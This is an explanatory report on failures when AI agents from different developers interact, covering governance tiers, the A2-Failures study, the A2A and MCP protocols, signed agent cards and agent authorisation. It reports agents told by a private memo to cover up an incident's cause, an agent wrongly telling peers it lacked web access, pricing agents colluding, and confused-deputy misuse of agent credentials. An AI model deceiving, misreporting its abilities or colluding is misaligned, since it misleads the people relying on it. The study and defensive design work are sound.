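# Connecting AI agents from different developers: failures of coordination, trust and accountability

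## What changes when agents come from different developers

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it plan a step towards a goal, use a tool to take that step, observe the result and continue from there. For example, an agent might read an inbox, find a free hour in a calendar, send an invitation and try another hour if the invitee declines. A model that only drafts an email on request is not an agent in this sense. Companies use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers. Their suppliers and customers are starting to do the same, so one company's agent may deal with another's in an exchange that neither company can fully see or control.

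An agent's harness is the software around its model. It turns the model's output into actions, such as a database query or a payment, and returns the results to the model as new input. It can also pause before a risky action until a person approves. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming. Two agents that run the same model in different harnesses may have quite different abilities, because the harness determines which files, programs and websites the model can reach.

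The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The developer builds the agent, and the deployer puts it to use. One company can fill all three roles, but often they are split. When an insurer buys a claims agent from a software firm, the firm is the developer and the insurer is both deployer and principal. A counterparty agent is an agent on the other side of an interaction that acts for a different principal.

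Using agents from different developers does not by itself reduce a company's control over them. If the insurer buys a second agent from another firm, it still decides what both agents may do, and it can still read their logs and switch them off. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) treats a vendor and its customer as joint deployers of one agent. (Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared the report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.) A company's control ends at the organisational boundary, the line past which it can no longer inspect, log or control what an agent does. This boundary is usually between companies, but it can also be inside one, because the report counts any unit with authority over its own agents as an organisation, even a single team.

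### An order for servers

Suppose a company uses an agent to buy servers. The agent has to agree a price with a hardware seller's agent, and a freight company's agent has to arrange the delivery. The buyer got its agent from a procurement software firm, the seller uses one from a cloud vendor, and the freight company wrote its own. The case extends an example in Reid and colleagues, in which a company authorises a procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware.

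| | Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Freight agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | The company that needs the servers | The hardware seller | The freight company |
| Knows | The specification, the date the servers must arrive, the $20,000 spending limit | The stock in the warehouse, the lowest price the seller will accept | Free trucks, delivery dates, freight rates |
| May do | Commit the buyer to spending up to $20,000 | Quote prices, reserve stock, accept an offer at or above the lowest price | Book deliveries |
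| Tools | The buyer's purchasing system | The seller's inventory and order systems | The freight company's booking system |

An agent knows what its model can reach through its instructions, its files, the messages it receives and the results of its tools. The buyer's agent cannot look up the seller's stock, and the seller's agent has no record of the buyer's $20,000 spending limit. One message would close some of these gaps, but more sharing is not a general remedy because other gaps protect someone. If the seller's agent learned the spending limit, it would have little reason to offer a price far below it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) gives stricter cases, in which a law firm's agent is not allowed to pass privileged documents to another firm and a payment agent is not allowed to share an issuer's credentials with a merchant.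 The difference in what the agents know can also grow over time, since an agent that deals with the same counterparty every month can learn how it bargains.

A permission is an action or a piece of data that a system allows an agent, and the system enforces it outside the model. For example, a purchasing system can enforce a $20,000 spending limit by rejecting any larger order. An instruction to the agent to "spend no more than $20,000" is not a permission, because the model may misread it or lose track of it over a long negotiation. In the server order, only the buyer's agent can commit the buyer's money, only the seller's agent can reserve the stock, and only the freight agent can book a truck. No agent can complete the order alone, so each principal depends on authority that somebody else granted.

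An agent's tools may not match its permissions. The buyer may be free to choose any carrier, but if its agent has no connection to any carrier's booking system, the agent has to ask. Tools can also give too much access, as when a login for the purchasing system opens supplier records that the agent should not read.

### Inside one company and across a boundary

A company that runs every agent in a process can manage them as a team. An earlier report on this simpler situation, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), describes a human-resources agent that processes a new employee and has to coordinate with an IT agent that opens accounts and a finance agent that sets up payroll. The company can give such agents a shared workspace, fix the format of their messages, test them together before launch and keep one set of logs.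 It also has the authority to stop any of them.

Teams of this kind also fail. In the words of the 2025 report, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". One agent's error becomes the next agent's input, and agents built on similar models tend to miss the same mistakes. Some difficulties therefore arise even without a boundary between developers, but the boundary removes many of the ways a company would find and correct them, and it adds some new difficulties.

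When agents come from different developers, nobody has designed or tested them together. In February 2025, Hammond, Chan and colleagues noted in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that developers built and tested AI systems in isolation even though the systems would soon interact. They ran a small experiment to show the danger. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on American driving rules, under which a driver moves right to let an ambulance through, and another copy on Indian rules, under which the driver moves left. Another model described road scenes to both. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

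The researchers deliberately chose rules that clashed, used GPT-3.5, which was already an old model, and gave the models no chance to agree on a side first. The numbers therefore don't measure how often agents fail in 2026, but the experiment isolates a mechanism. Both models had the same aim and followed sensible rules. Each would have passed a test in its own country, and the trouble appeared only when they met.

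Agents that can exchange messages still have to mean the same thing by them. Reid and colleagues point out that a field named "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things to two agents even when both use the same message format. In the server order, the agents might differ over "price". The seller's agent quotes $19,400, without delivery. The buyer's agent records $19,400 as the full cost and accepts. The freight agent then charges $900, which brings the total to $20,300, above the limit, although every message was true. If a single company had built all the agents, it could have defined what "price" includes once for all of them.

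The agents' interests also diverge. The buyer and the seller both gain if the sale goes through, but they disagree about how to split the gain. Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals. They call it miscoordination when agents with the same goal fail to work together, and conflict when agents with partly different goals reach a result that leaves everyone worse off than necessary. Collusion is when agents cooperate where they should compete, as when rival shops' pricing agents keep prices high.

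They expected miscoordination to ease as models became better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They did not expect the same for conflict and collusion, because the problem there lies in the agents' goals, and they thought more capable agents might even produce worse outcomes. This seems right, and it is a reason not to simply wait for better models. For example, a better model may ask whether $19,400 includes delivery, but it has no more reason than a weaker one to reveal the seller's lowest price.

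Each company also sees only its own side of the exchange. The buyer's logs show the messages its agent sent and received, but not which stock figure the seller's agent had read, which model produced its answers, or what instructions it had. If the seller's agent offers twelve servers and the seller ships eight, the buyer cannot tell whether the agent lied or used an outdated record. The two companies' logs, identity systems and monitoring remain separate unless somebody connects them.

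Mistakes are also harder to undo. Inside one company, a manager can cancel an order. But once the buyer's agent has committed to a purchase from another company, the seller may have set the stock aside and the freight company may have sent a truck, and the buyer cannot reverse those steps alone. It has to rely on goodwill, a contract or a court. These all depend on people and take longer than the agents, which may have made the deal in seconds.

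The boundary between developers adds to the rate of failure, but how much it adds is much less certain. Shekkizhar and colleagues compared a central coordinator with separate agents in one group of scenarios, in which a growing team of agents answered requests for data. Neither arrangement performed better overall, and the total scores could not show which cause was responsible for a drop in performance. These agents also shared a goal, so the comparison does not measure the effect of opposing interests.

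### Three tiers of common rules

Boundaries differ in how much the parties on either side have agreed on beforehand. In the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents in them.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. The server order would fall here if the buyer, the warehouse and the trucks were divisions of a single corporation that controlled all three agents. Under federated governance, several organisations keep control of their own agents but accept common rules, which they negotiate among themselves or take from a mediator such as an online marketplace. International aviation works this way. A flight from Sydney to Singapore passes between two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, and it is routine because both countries follow a shared framework. In an open environment,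 there is no common authority, and the buyer's agent finds a seller's agent on the internet that nobody vouches for.

| Tier | What the deployer can do alone | What depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | Set message formats and permissions, log every step, test the whole system, require human review, shut down any agent | Little, apart from better research methods, for example for testing many agents at once |
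| Federated governance | Restrict its own agents, require human approval for large purchases, keep information about each counterparty separate, test against simulated counterparties | Shared definitions, a common identity system, logs that all parties can trust, cooling-off periods, dispute rules, joint tests |
| Open environment | Keep tasks narrow and tools few, cap spending and the rate of actions, treat every counterparty as untrusted, or stay out | Proof of who stands behind an agent, reliable reputation records, a way to halt a failure that spreads between platforms |

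The middle column lists some controls at every tier. Even on the open internet, a deployer can put a hard limit on what its agent spends. But the remaining controls increasingly protect the deployer from the interaction, and fewer of them can repair it. In the server order, for example, the buyer can require a manager's signature on any purchase above $5,000 at every tier, but it can get a week in which to cancel only if the seller or the marketplace agrees.

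For the open tier, Reid and colleagues describe two opposite designs. One restricts the agent so tightly that it can do little harm, for instance by letting it answer questions only from a fixed catalogue. The other gives the agent wide freedom and relies on voluntary standards that let agents prove their identity and check each other's records. They judge the infrastructure for the second design to be largely immature, so for now it is much riskier.

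A system can also change tier without anyone deciding that it should. A company may build a customer-service agent for human customers, control everything on its side, and assume the system is under singular governance. If a customer then sends their own agent to request a refund, the company is dealing with software it does not govern. The company may not even know this, because it cannot force the customer's agent to identify itself as an agent.

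The tiers sort situations by who can act, not by how likely a failure is, so a careless singular deployment may well be riskier than a narrow agent on the open internet. The report presents its controls as options that could work in principle, without testing each one.

As of mid-2026, the upper two tiers also had few examples. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and commonly found productivity agents for employees and customer-facing agents with narrow tasks and strict limits. Deliberate coordination between several agents was rare, and they had not yet seen an organisation use explicit protocols to connect agents from different business functions. When companies did let agents bargain with outsiders, the outsiders were usually people. For example, the software firm Pactum runs agents that negotiate for Walmart with suppliers, who were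 still human.

One exception is a service Mastercard launched in Australia in January 2026, which lets certain bank customers authorise an agent to complete purchases and lets the merchant and the bank recognise that an agent made the payment. Another is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that consumers have taken up and that can check in to flights and deal with customer-service systems on the open web. The consultation covered a selection of firms in a fast-moving market, so it is a fair guide to the starting point but a poor guide to how quickly the market is changing.

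### The A2-Failures study

Researchers have few deployments to observe, so they have had to set up encounters between agents. In a study from October 2026, Shekkizhar and colleagues, a group led from Salesforce with members at four universities, recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios. From these they derived A2-Failures ("A2" stands for "agent-to-agent"), a catalogue of 20 ways in which agents with separate principals fail.

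Each agent ran in its own container, a sealed software environment, with private documents, login credentials, tools and a written brief from its principal. The agents shared no files and could reach each other only through a central hub. The hub offered four commands: list the other agents, send a message, wait for messages, and submit the finished work. Only the lead agent could submit the work. The agents ran in three harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and Cursor) with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The researchers varied the scenario, message protocol, harness and model, and tried to change one at a time.

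The scenarios fall into eight families. The agents share a goal in four of them: legal work (224 scenarios), a growing company's data requests (83), customer records (48) and risk management (19). They have mixed motives in two, software engineering (46) and security incidents (10), and opposing goals in the other two, commerce (32) and contract negotiation (26). Cooperative work makes up 374 of the 488 scenarios, or about 77 per cent, and legal work alone makes up nearly half. The study therefore has more evidence about agents that share a goal than about agents that bargain, like the buyer's and seller's agents in the server order.

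The researchers scored each run at three layers. The lowest layer records events in each agent's environment, such as tool calls and file changes. The middle layer scores the finished product, using exact checks where possible and, in the legal scenarios, a language model that grades against a list of criteria. The top layer covers how each agent behaved towards its counterparties and whether it served its principal. In the server order, the lowest layer would show whether the seller's agent queried the inventory before it promised twelve servers. The middle layer would compare the final order with what the buyer needed. The top layer would show if the buyer's agent got the right servers but revealed its spending limit, which a single score for the finished order would miss.

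To build the catalogue, the researchers first had software tag events in the logs, such as an agent that filed its work while a request was still open. They then read and annotated the runs until no new categories appeared, and checked the tags that mattered most against the environment records. The resulting categories follow the course of an exchange:

- **Discovery and delegation** (five failure modes): an agent does not find the right counterparty, or hands over a task badly.
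- **Grounding and consistency** (five): an agent acts on a wrong picture of what the other side holds, or the two sides file records that disagree.
- **Verification** (four): an agent relies on a claim without checking it, or notices a contradiction and does nothing about it.
- **Conduct and fidelity** (six): an agent acts against its own principal's interests or against the rules of the exchange.

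The researchers state two limits on how these results can be used. First, they ran each model in a harness that suits it (all the Anthropic models ran in Claude Code, for example), so when one agent does worse than another, the data cannot fully separate the model's effect from the harness's. Second, the study establishes which failures occur but not how often, so a company cannot apply a percentage from it to its own agents. Even a statement that some behaviour never occurred in the runs depends on the tagging. Analysis agents largely did this tagging, and the researchers then checked it by hand as far as they could. They accept that it may have missed failures, and they have published the run logs, so others can check.

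In the security family of scenarios, the researchers gave one agent a private memo telling it to cover up the cause of an incident. The results show how agents behave when a principal orders them to deceive, and are not evidence that agents deceive unprompted. The study also leaves out deliberate attacks by outsiders, such as prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions in text it was reading only as material for its task, so the failures in the catalogue arose without any such attacker.

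## Finding and connecting to another company's agent

Before the buyer's agent can order servers, it has to find a seller's agent, learn what that agent offers and send it a request in a form it can process. If the two companies wrote software only for this connection, they would have to do so again for every new partner. Protocols, which are published rules for how programs exchange messages, let each company build its side once.

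The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. An MCP server is a program that lists the operations an agent can perform on, say, an inventory database. The agent picks one, and the server runs it and returns the result. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects an agent to another agent. The second agent can plan, use its own tools, ask questions in return and take days to answer. In the server order, the seller's agent could use MCP to look up stock in the seller's systems, and the buyer's agent could use A2A to ask the seller's agent for a quote.

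MCP and A2A overlap in practice. Shekkizhar and colleagues built the messaging commands of their A2A-Failures hub as MCP tools, so the agents reached each other through a protocol meant for tools. According to Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026), the reference agents from IAB Tech Lab, an online advertising standards body, mainly use MCP and reserve A2A for conversational queries.

In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (August 2026), Rachel Neriya Schifter of Eon, a cloud data company, offers a rule for choosing between MCP and A2A. Eon uses MCP when the caller decides what an answer means, and A2A when the other side does. If the buyer's agent queried the seller's stock table through MCP, it might get the number twelve and have to work out whether that includes units set aside for other customers, which the seller's agent is better placed to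 know.

One body now maintains both protocols. Google announced A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation, in August 2026, as A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) announced. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) launched in December 2025 and had 305 member organisations by 22 October 2026. It maintains the standards, but A2A has no central operator and each company runs its own agents, so two companies that adopt A2A share a message format but have no common authority.

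### From a web domain to a finished task

The buyer's agent adds a fixed path, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, to the seller's web domain and downloads the agent card, a machine-readable description published by the agent's operator. The seller can also send its card to the buyer directly or list it in a private registry, but Rijo notes that A2A defines no standard way to query a registry. A2A is therefore more useful to a buyer that already knows which seller it wants than to one that is still looking.

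A card for the seller's agent could look like this. It omits some fields of a full card and shortens the web address.

```json
{
  "name": "Server Sales Agent",
  "description": "Quotes and sells server hardware from stock. Prices exclude delivery.",
  "provider": { "organization": "Example Hardware" },
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "agents.seller.example/a2a",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
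      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true },
  "securitySchemes": {
    "customerToken": { "httpAuthSecurityScheme": { "scheme": "Bearer" } }
  },
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "quote-servers",
      "name": "Quote servers",
      "description": "Returns a price and the number in stock for a specification.",
      "tags": ["servers", "quotes"],
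      "examples": ["Price for 12 rack servers with 256 GB of memory each"]
    }
  ]
}
```

The `supportedInterfaces` field gives the agent's address, the message format and the version of A2A. The `capabilities` field shows that the agent can send updates while it works. The `securitySchemes` field specifies how a caller must prove its identity, and `skills` lists the tasks on offer. Software can process the address and the version exactly, but the descriptions are ordinary prose that a model has to interpret. The card has no standard field for what a price includes, so the sentence "Prices exclude delivery" would have prevented the $900 mistake in the server order only if the buyer's model had read and applied it.

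Next, the buyer's agent authenticates by proving which customer it belongs to. A2A accepts several existing methods, such as an API key (a secret string that the seller issues to each customer), a token from a login service, or certificates that both computers present. The card names the method but does not include the secret, so someone at the seller usually has to open an account for the buyer first. First contact between two companies therefore still tends to involve people. After authenticating, the agent can ask for an extended card with more detail, which the seller might use to show volume discounts only to established customers.

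The buyer's agent then sends its specification in a message, which can contain text, files and structured data. The seller's agent either replies at once or opens a task, a unit of work with its own identifier and a state that the buyer's agent can track.

| State | What it could mean in the server order |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The seller's agent has received the request |
| Working | It is checking stock and prices |
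| Input required | It asks whether the buyer would accept a different processor |
| Authorisation required | It needs proof that the buyer may order on account |
| Completed | The quote is ready |
| Failed | The inventory system is down |
| Cancelled | The buyer's agent has withdrawn the request |
| Rejected | The seller does not ship to the buyer's country |

The two "required" states pause the task until the caller supplies what is missing. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a guide from an open-source project for agent infrastructure, shows an agent pausing this way before it restarts a payment service in production. The last four states in the table are final, so a task in any of them accepts no more messages. If the buyer wants two more servers after the quote is complete, its agent must open a new task, which it can link to the old one through a shared conversation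 identifier.

The buyer's agent can hold the connection open until the result arrives, check the task's status at intervals, receive a stream of updates, or register an address that the seller's system calls when there is an update. The last option suits an order that waits two days for a manager. The result comes back as an artifact, such as a PDF quote or a set of structured fields.

The buyer's agent sees only what the seller's agent returns, not its reasoning, memory or tools. This keeps the seller's lowest price private, but it also means that a "completed" status is the seller's own report on its work. A2A delivers that report in a standard form and does not check whether the servers exist.

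### What version 1.0 changed

The A2A project froze version 1.0, its first stable specification, on 12 March 2026. Ghumare warns in *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* that nearly everything in the 2025 guides, including Ghumare's own, is now wrong at the level of individual fields. By November 2026, the stable version was 1.0.1 and version 1.1 was a release candidate.

The guide's second part, the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, lists the differences. Instead of one address, a card now gives a list in order of preference, with one entry for each message format. The operations have new names, and the states "rejected" and "authorisation required" are new. The older states have new labels, so a program that waits for `working` will not recognise `TASK_STATE_WORKING`. The card had already moved to a new path in version 0.3, in July 2025.

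A calling agent can now ask for a list of its tasks, which helps it recover after a crash. Previously, if it lost a task's identifier, it lost the work as well.

A company can upgrade all its own agents together, but the buyer cannot make the seller upgrade, so companies will run different versions of A2A for some time. To limit the resulting errors, A2A has the caller state its version with each request. A server that does not support that version returns an error instead of processing the request incorrectly. The project's software libraries also arrived at different times. The JavaScript library reached 1.0 on 22 July, four months after the specification, while the Python library can handle both 0.3 and 1.0. Eon was still using 0.3 in August.

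### What a signed card proves

The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* lists signed agent cards among the features of version 1.0. To sign a card, the seller runs its text and a secret key through a mathematical function and attaches the result. The buyer's software checks this signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the card since it was signed. According to AGNTCY, the signature lets a caller confirm that the card came from the domain it claims.

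*A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a guide from the software vendor API7, points out that a signed card offers protection only if the caller checks who signed it and whether the signing algorithm is one it accepts. It adds that the signature does not authenticate later requests, so the buyer and the seller still need a login method for those.

A signature also does not make the card's content true. The seller could promise delivery within a day in a signed card when its warehouse is empty, and the signature would still be valid. A fraudster could also register a domain that looks like the seller's and sign a card for it. The Linux Foundation describes signed cards as identity verification, which is accurate if "identity" means control of a domain and a key. A buyer needs other evidence, such as an entry in a trusted registry, to check whether the company behind the domain exists or pays its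 debts.

### Eon's deployment

Eon's account is useful because it covers a system in daily use and records where the protocol fell short. The company built an assistant, Buzz, which answers questions in plain language using a customer's cloud inventory, sales records, support desk and call transcripts. One agent receives each question, picks a specialist agent to handle it and assembles the reply. About twenty of the specialists run inside the same service as Buzz and need no protocol.

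Eon moved other agents outside that service. Its triage agent holds production credentials that Buzz should not have, and another agent, which interprets customers' data, changes on a different schedule from the assistant. Eon could have written its own connection for each of these. But some customers may also want to plug in agents that their own teams built, on frameworks Eon does not run and with source code it will never see. Neither side can write a custom contract for the other in that case, so Eon adopted A2A.

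Eon found the agent card the most useful part of the protocol. A customer's administrator pastes in an address and credentials, Buzz fetches the card and imports the skills, and the next question can go to the new agent. Eon's software turns the card into a tool description for the model that routes questions, so when Buzz uses the new agent depends on how that agent describes itself.

This is convenient, but an agent whose card overstates its abilities will receive questions it cannot answer, and a seller in a marketplace would have a reason to write such a card. Eon added a setting that separates the agents Buzz may choose on its own from those it uses only when a person names them. Eon also checks every address a customer supplies, because a malicious address could make Eon's servers send requests to internal systems that outsiders cannot reach.

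Eon found two kinds of information for which A2A has no adequate place. One is the identity of the person asking. Teams and regions at the same company can define "active customer" differently, so the right answer depends on who is asking. But a question sent to another agent normally carries only the identity of the service that sent it. Eon works around this by putting the user's name in the conversation identifier. The receiving agent extracts the name and reads the data with that user's own token, the credential that limits what the person may see.

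The workaround relies on Eon controlling both agents. Version 1.0 advises callers not to supply their own conversation identifier unless they know how the other side will process it, and a buyer seldom knows this about a seller. In the server order, the seller's agent could verify that a request comes from the buyer's company, but no standard field would show which employee asked, so the agent could not reliably apply a rule that only the buyer's IT department may order on account.

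The other gap, which Eon calls the biggest it encountered, is provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from. Suppose Buzz reports that tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week, and the person who asked forwards the sentence to a colleague. The colleague cannot check the number because the sentence does not include which tables it came from or what counted as a success.

Eon wrote an extension that sends information about the data along with the text of the answer. Any company can define an A2A extension, but Eon's solves the problem only when both agents support it. According to AGNTCY, A2A's guidance is to treat extension data from an outside party as untrusted. A provenance record from the seller's agent would still be the seller's statement, though it would give the buyer something specific to check.

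Eon would still choose A2A again because its system receives an agent's abilities as data while running, so a customer can add an agent without Eon releasing new code. It says it could have built the rest of the protocol itself, and in a few places effectively did. This fairly narrow endorsement appears on the website of the foundation that maintains A2A. Eon also owned both ends of the connections for which it describes workarounds. The account is therefore good evidence that A2A makes agents easier to connect, but much weaker evidence of how A2A performs when the other agent works for someone with opposing interests.

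### Agents that contact nobody

Agents do not always use a working connection. In the A2-Failures scenarios, Shekkizhar and colleagues found that lead agents often contacted no one, even when they had access to the full directory of their peers.

Whether lead agents contacted their peers depended largely on the wording of the task. In the legal scenarios, the researchers varied whether the task named the peer that held a missing document. The lead agent wrote to that peer when the task named it, but sent fewer messages when it had to notice the gap itself, although the directory was the same. Peers' descriptions of themselves and the size of the directory also affected contact. Some lead agents decided that their peers had no role in the work. Others drafted without the missing material, and one explained that it was "treating the available records as the drafting basis".

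These agents shared a goal, so the lead had nothing to gain from silence. It is less clear whether the habit comes from the models or their harnesses because, as the researchers point out, the result of a task with no hint depends on both the model's judgement and the harness's instructions about when to use tools. Either way, a deployer can act on the finding by stating in the task which agent to ask and what information it holds. "Arrange delivery of twelve servers by 1 March" leaves the buyer's agent to realise that it lacks a truck schedule, so the deployer could instead write "Ask the freight agent, which holds the truck schedule, for a delivery date before 1 March". But this works only when the person writing the task already knows what each counterparty holds, and across an organisational boundary the agent was often supposed to find that out.

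A harness could instead require the agent to check the directory before it submits anything. This would not solve the whole problem, because some agents also misjudged their own abilities. One agent could fetch web pages by running a short script, but it told its peers that it had no web access because its built-in browser tool was switched off. This kind of mistake can make a team fail a task even when it has all the necessary abilities. An accurate card would not have been enough, since the agent denied the ability to its peers. The researchers recommend keeping what an agent advertises in line with what it believes it can do. A developer can test this by asking the agent to perform each skill on its card.

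Other agents made contact but handled the replies badly. Some kept asking the same peer for a document after the peer had replied that the document was unavailable. In the scenarios about a growing company, this led to loops of questions among the whole team, which never submitted its work. Adding new agents also often disrupted routing that had worked before. A company that adds a supplier's agent to its directory should therefore retest its existing connections.

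The researchers also replaced A2A's message formats with a direct relay between the agents. This change of transport made no systematic difference to the outcomes, which varied instead with message length and the number of agents. A company can therefore choose a transport for practical reasons. Plain web requests, for example, are easy to debug from a command line.

Protocols may still matter, because the comparison changed how messages travelled but left their content free-form. Shekkizhar and colleagues think protocols could help by adding structured fields for what an agent can do, where its information came from and what it may disclose. Experience with its own product led Eon to make a similar request for provenance, which strengthens the case for adding that field.

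### Adoption and incompatible versions

More than 150 organisations back A2A, according to A2A Protocol, though an organisation can back a standard without using it. Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft have built support for A2A into their agent platforms, and ServiceNow, Salesforce, Atlassian and SAP use it to connect workflows across their products. The project reports production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. None of this shows how many tasks pass from one company to another.

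Published agent cards are a more direct measure, because anyone can look for them at the standard path. Kin Lane, who runs the API Evangelist site and works on APIs.io, a catalogue of web services, began collecting them in 2026. The July results gave *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) its title. In August, *The A2A Standard* (API Evangelist, 2026), an AI-generated report, counted 65 organisations with a card, ten of which had one that a standard-compliant program could read. The catalogue's page *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* later listed 421 providers, with 258 cards that passed its checks and 124 that failed a serious check. Another 36 were still at the old path, which current programs do not check. By mid-November, *X Has A Docs Platform Agent Card. What Reddit And Meta Publish* (Lane, 2026) referred to 934 conformant cards.

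The number of readable cards has clearly grown, though some of the rise may come from a wider search. It is harder to determine what share follows the current standard. The catalogue's stated grading standard is version 1.0, but it marks down cards for using the field `supportedInterfaces` instead of `additionalInterfaces`. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide, `supportedInterfaces` is the correct field in 1.0. Some of the failed cards may therefore be the most up to date, and many of those that passed declare version 0.3. Since even the catalogue appears to mix up the two versions, a buyer's agent should expect to meet both and be able to read either.

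A valid card also does not guarantee a useful agent. Lane (2026), in *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work*, found that most companies in a series of comparisons had a card with one generic skill, supplied by their documentation host. OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, was an exception, and its competitors Magic Eden and Rarible had not yet matched it. If the hardware seller had only a documentation card, the buyer's agent would find and read it without error but be unable to get a quote.

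Two agents can both follow version 1.0 of the A2A protocol and still disagree about which seller a request is meant for. Suppose a software vendor runs sales agents for a hundred hardware sellers on one server. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that a request may identify the seller through its address, its credentials or its content, and that the operator must decide which of these to use. If they conflict and the operator has made no clear choice, one seller's customer might reach another seller's agent.

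Separate standards are also appearing around A2A. The *ARD Specification* (for Agentic Resource Discovery) describes a way to search for agents, tools and MCP servers, which would help a buyer who has no seller in mind, a case A2A does not cover. MCP is also changing. A release candidate discussed in the Agentic AI Foundation's *56 things we learned from MCP Dev Summit Bengaluru* deprecates several early features, so they still work but are marked for later removal. It also moves MCP towards stateless operation, in which a server does not have to remember earlier requests. MCP and A2A are therefore more likely to create work through new versions than to compete for the same job, because every company has to keep its own systems up to date and work with partners that upgrade late.

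The card counts don't show how many servers require authentication. The catalogue checks whether a card has the right structure, but a card can name a login method even if its server accepts requests without credentials. Only sending such a request would show whether the server accepts it. The seller can run this test on its own server before publishing a card, and the buyer can ask to see the result before sending an order.

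## Limiting what each agent is allowed to do

A login shows the seller which company an agent belongs to, but not what the company has authorised the agent to do. This matters most when an agent has more authority than whoever is making a request, because they can then use the agent to do what they could not do themselves. Security researchers call a program misused in this way a confused deputy.

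### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's users ran a compiler (a program that translates code) and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also stored usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files there. The same directory held the billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the billing information.

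The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from both the user and Tymshare, with no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had good reasons to write there. The remedy was a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. If the user had needed to supply a capability instead of a file name, they could not have supplied one for the billing file.

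Like the compiler, an agent takes requests from one party and carries them out with credentials from another. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that the user, the agent that chooses the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. The compiler at least received the file name in a fixed place, but a model receives both its principal's instructions and a stranger's message as text. Reid and colleagues note that developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind an instruction.

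In the server order, the freight agent serves many customers, so it can change the delivery address of any shipment. Suppose the buyer's agent asks it to redirect a shipment that belongs to another company. The booking system receives a valid request from the freight company's own agent, so it makes the change.

Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, separates two checks that the booking system should have made: whether the agent may perform this kind of action, and whether the principal it is acting for has a right to this particular item. The freight agent may change addresses, but the buyer does not own the shipment. Reece warns that if an agent is given all of its principal's permissions as a shortcut, anyone who takes over the agent will have the principal's full authority.

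### Harmless permissions that become harmful together

Suppose the buyer has one agent that reads confidential contracts but cannot contact outsiders, and another that writes to suppliers but cannot open contracts. Each is fairly safe alone. But if the first agent sends the second a summary that ends up in a message to the seller, the terms have left the company even though both agents stayed within their permissions.

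Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* why ordinary checks miss this. The check on the tool that opened the contract and the check on the tool that sent the email were each correct for their own step. But permission to read a document does not have to include permission to transmit it, so a company needs a separate decision at each point where the information moves on.

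One partial remedy is to forbid any session from combining access to sensitive data with an outside channel. In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) built a gate between agents and their tools that issues a permission for each call and whose policy can include this rule. A separate program checks the gate's policy before deployment and lists the combinations that could still leak data.

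This works when one system issues all the permissions. If the buyer runs the contracts agent and a consultancy runs the agent that writes to suppliers, neither company has the full list of permissions. AgentCap also lets agents pass information to each other, because a message doesn't authorise the recipient to use a tool, but the harm from sharing a contract summary comes from the information itself. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, name limits on combined permissions as one of the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation.

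### OAuth and the missing middle of the chain

Most of the proposals for agents build on OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may read your calendar. The user logs in at an authorisation server and approves the request. The server then issues an access token with a scope (the list of permitted actions) and an expiry time. The app presents this token to the calendar service and never receives the user's password.

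According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth assumes that a person is there to consent and that authority passes only once, from the person's app to a service. But an agent may start work at night, when no one is there to consent, and hand part of it to another agent. Companies that use OAuth unchanged tend either to let the agent reuse the person's token, so the two look the same in the records, or to give the agent a permanent key with broad access.

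*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a token that names both parties, the user in the `sub` (subject) field and the agent in the `act` (actor) field. Earlier in 2025, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* had proposed building such tokens on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that already issues tokens with information about the person who logged in. Eon had no standard place for this information when it put the user's name in A2A's conversation identifier. Such a token proves that the user consented, but whether a website must then admit the agent is a legal question.

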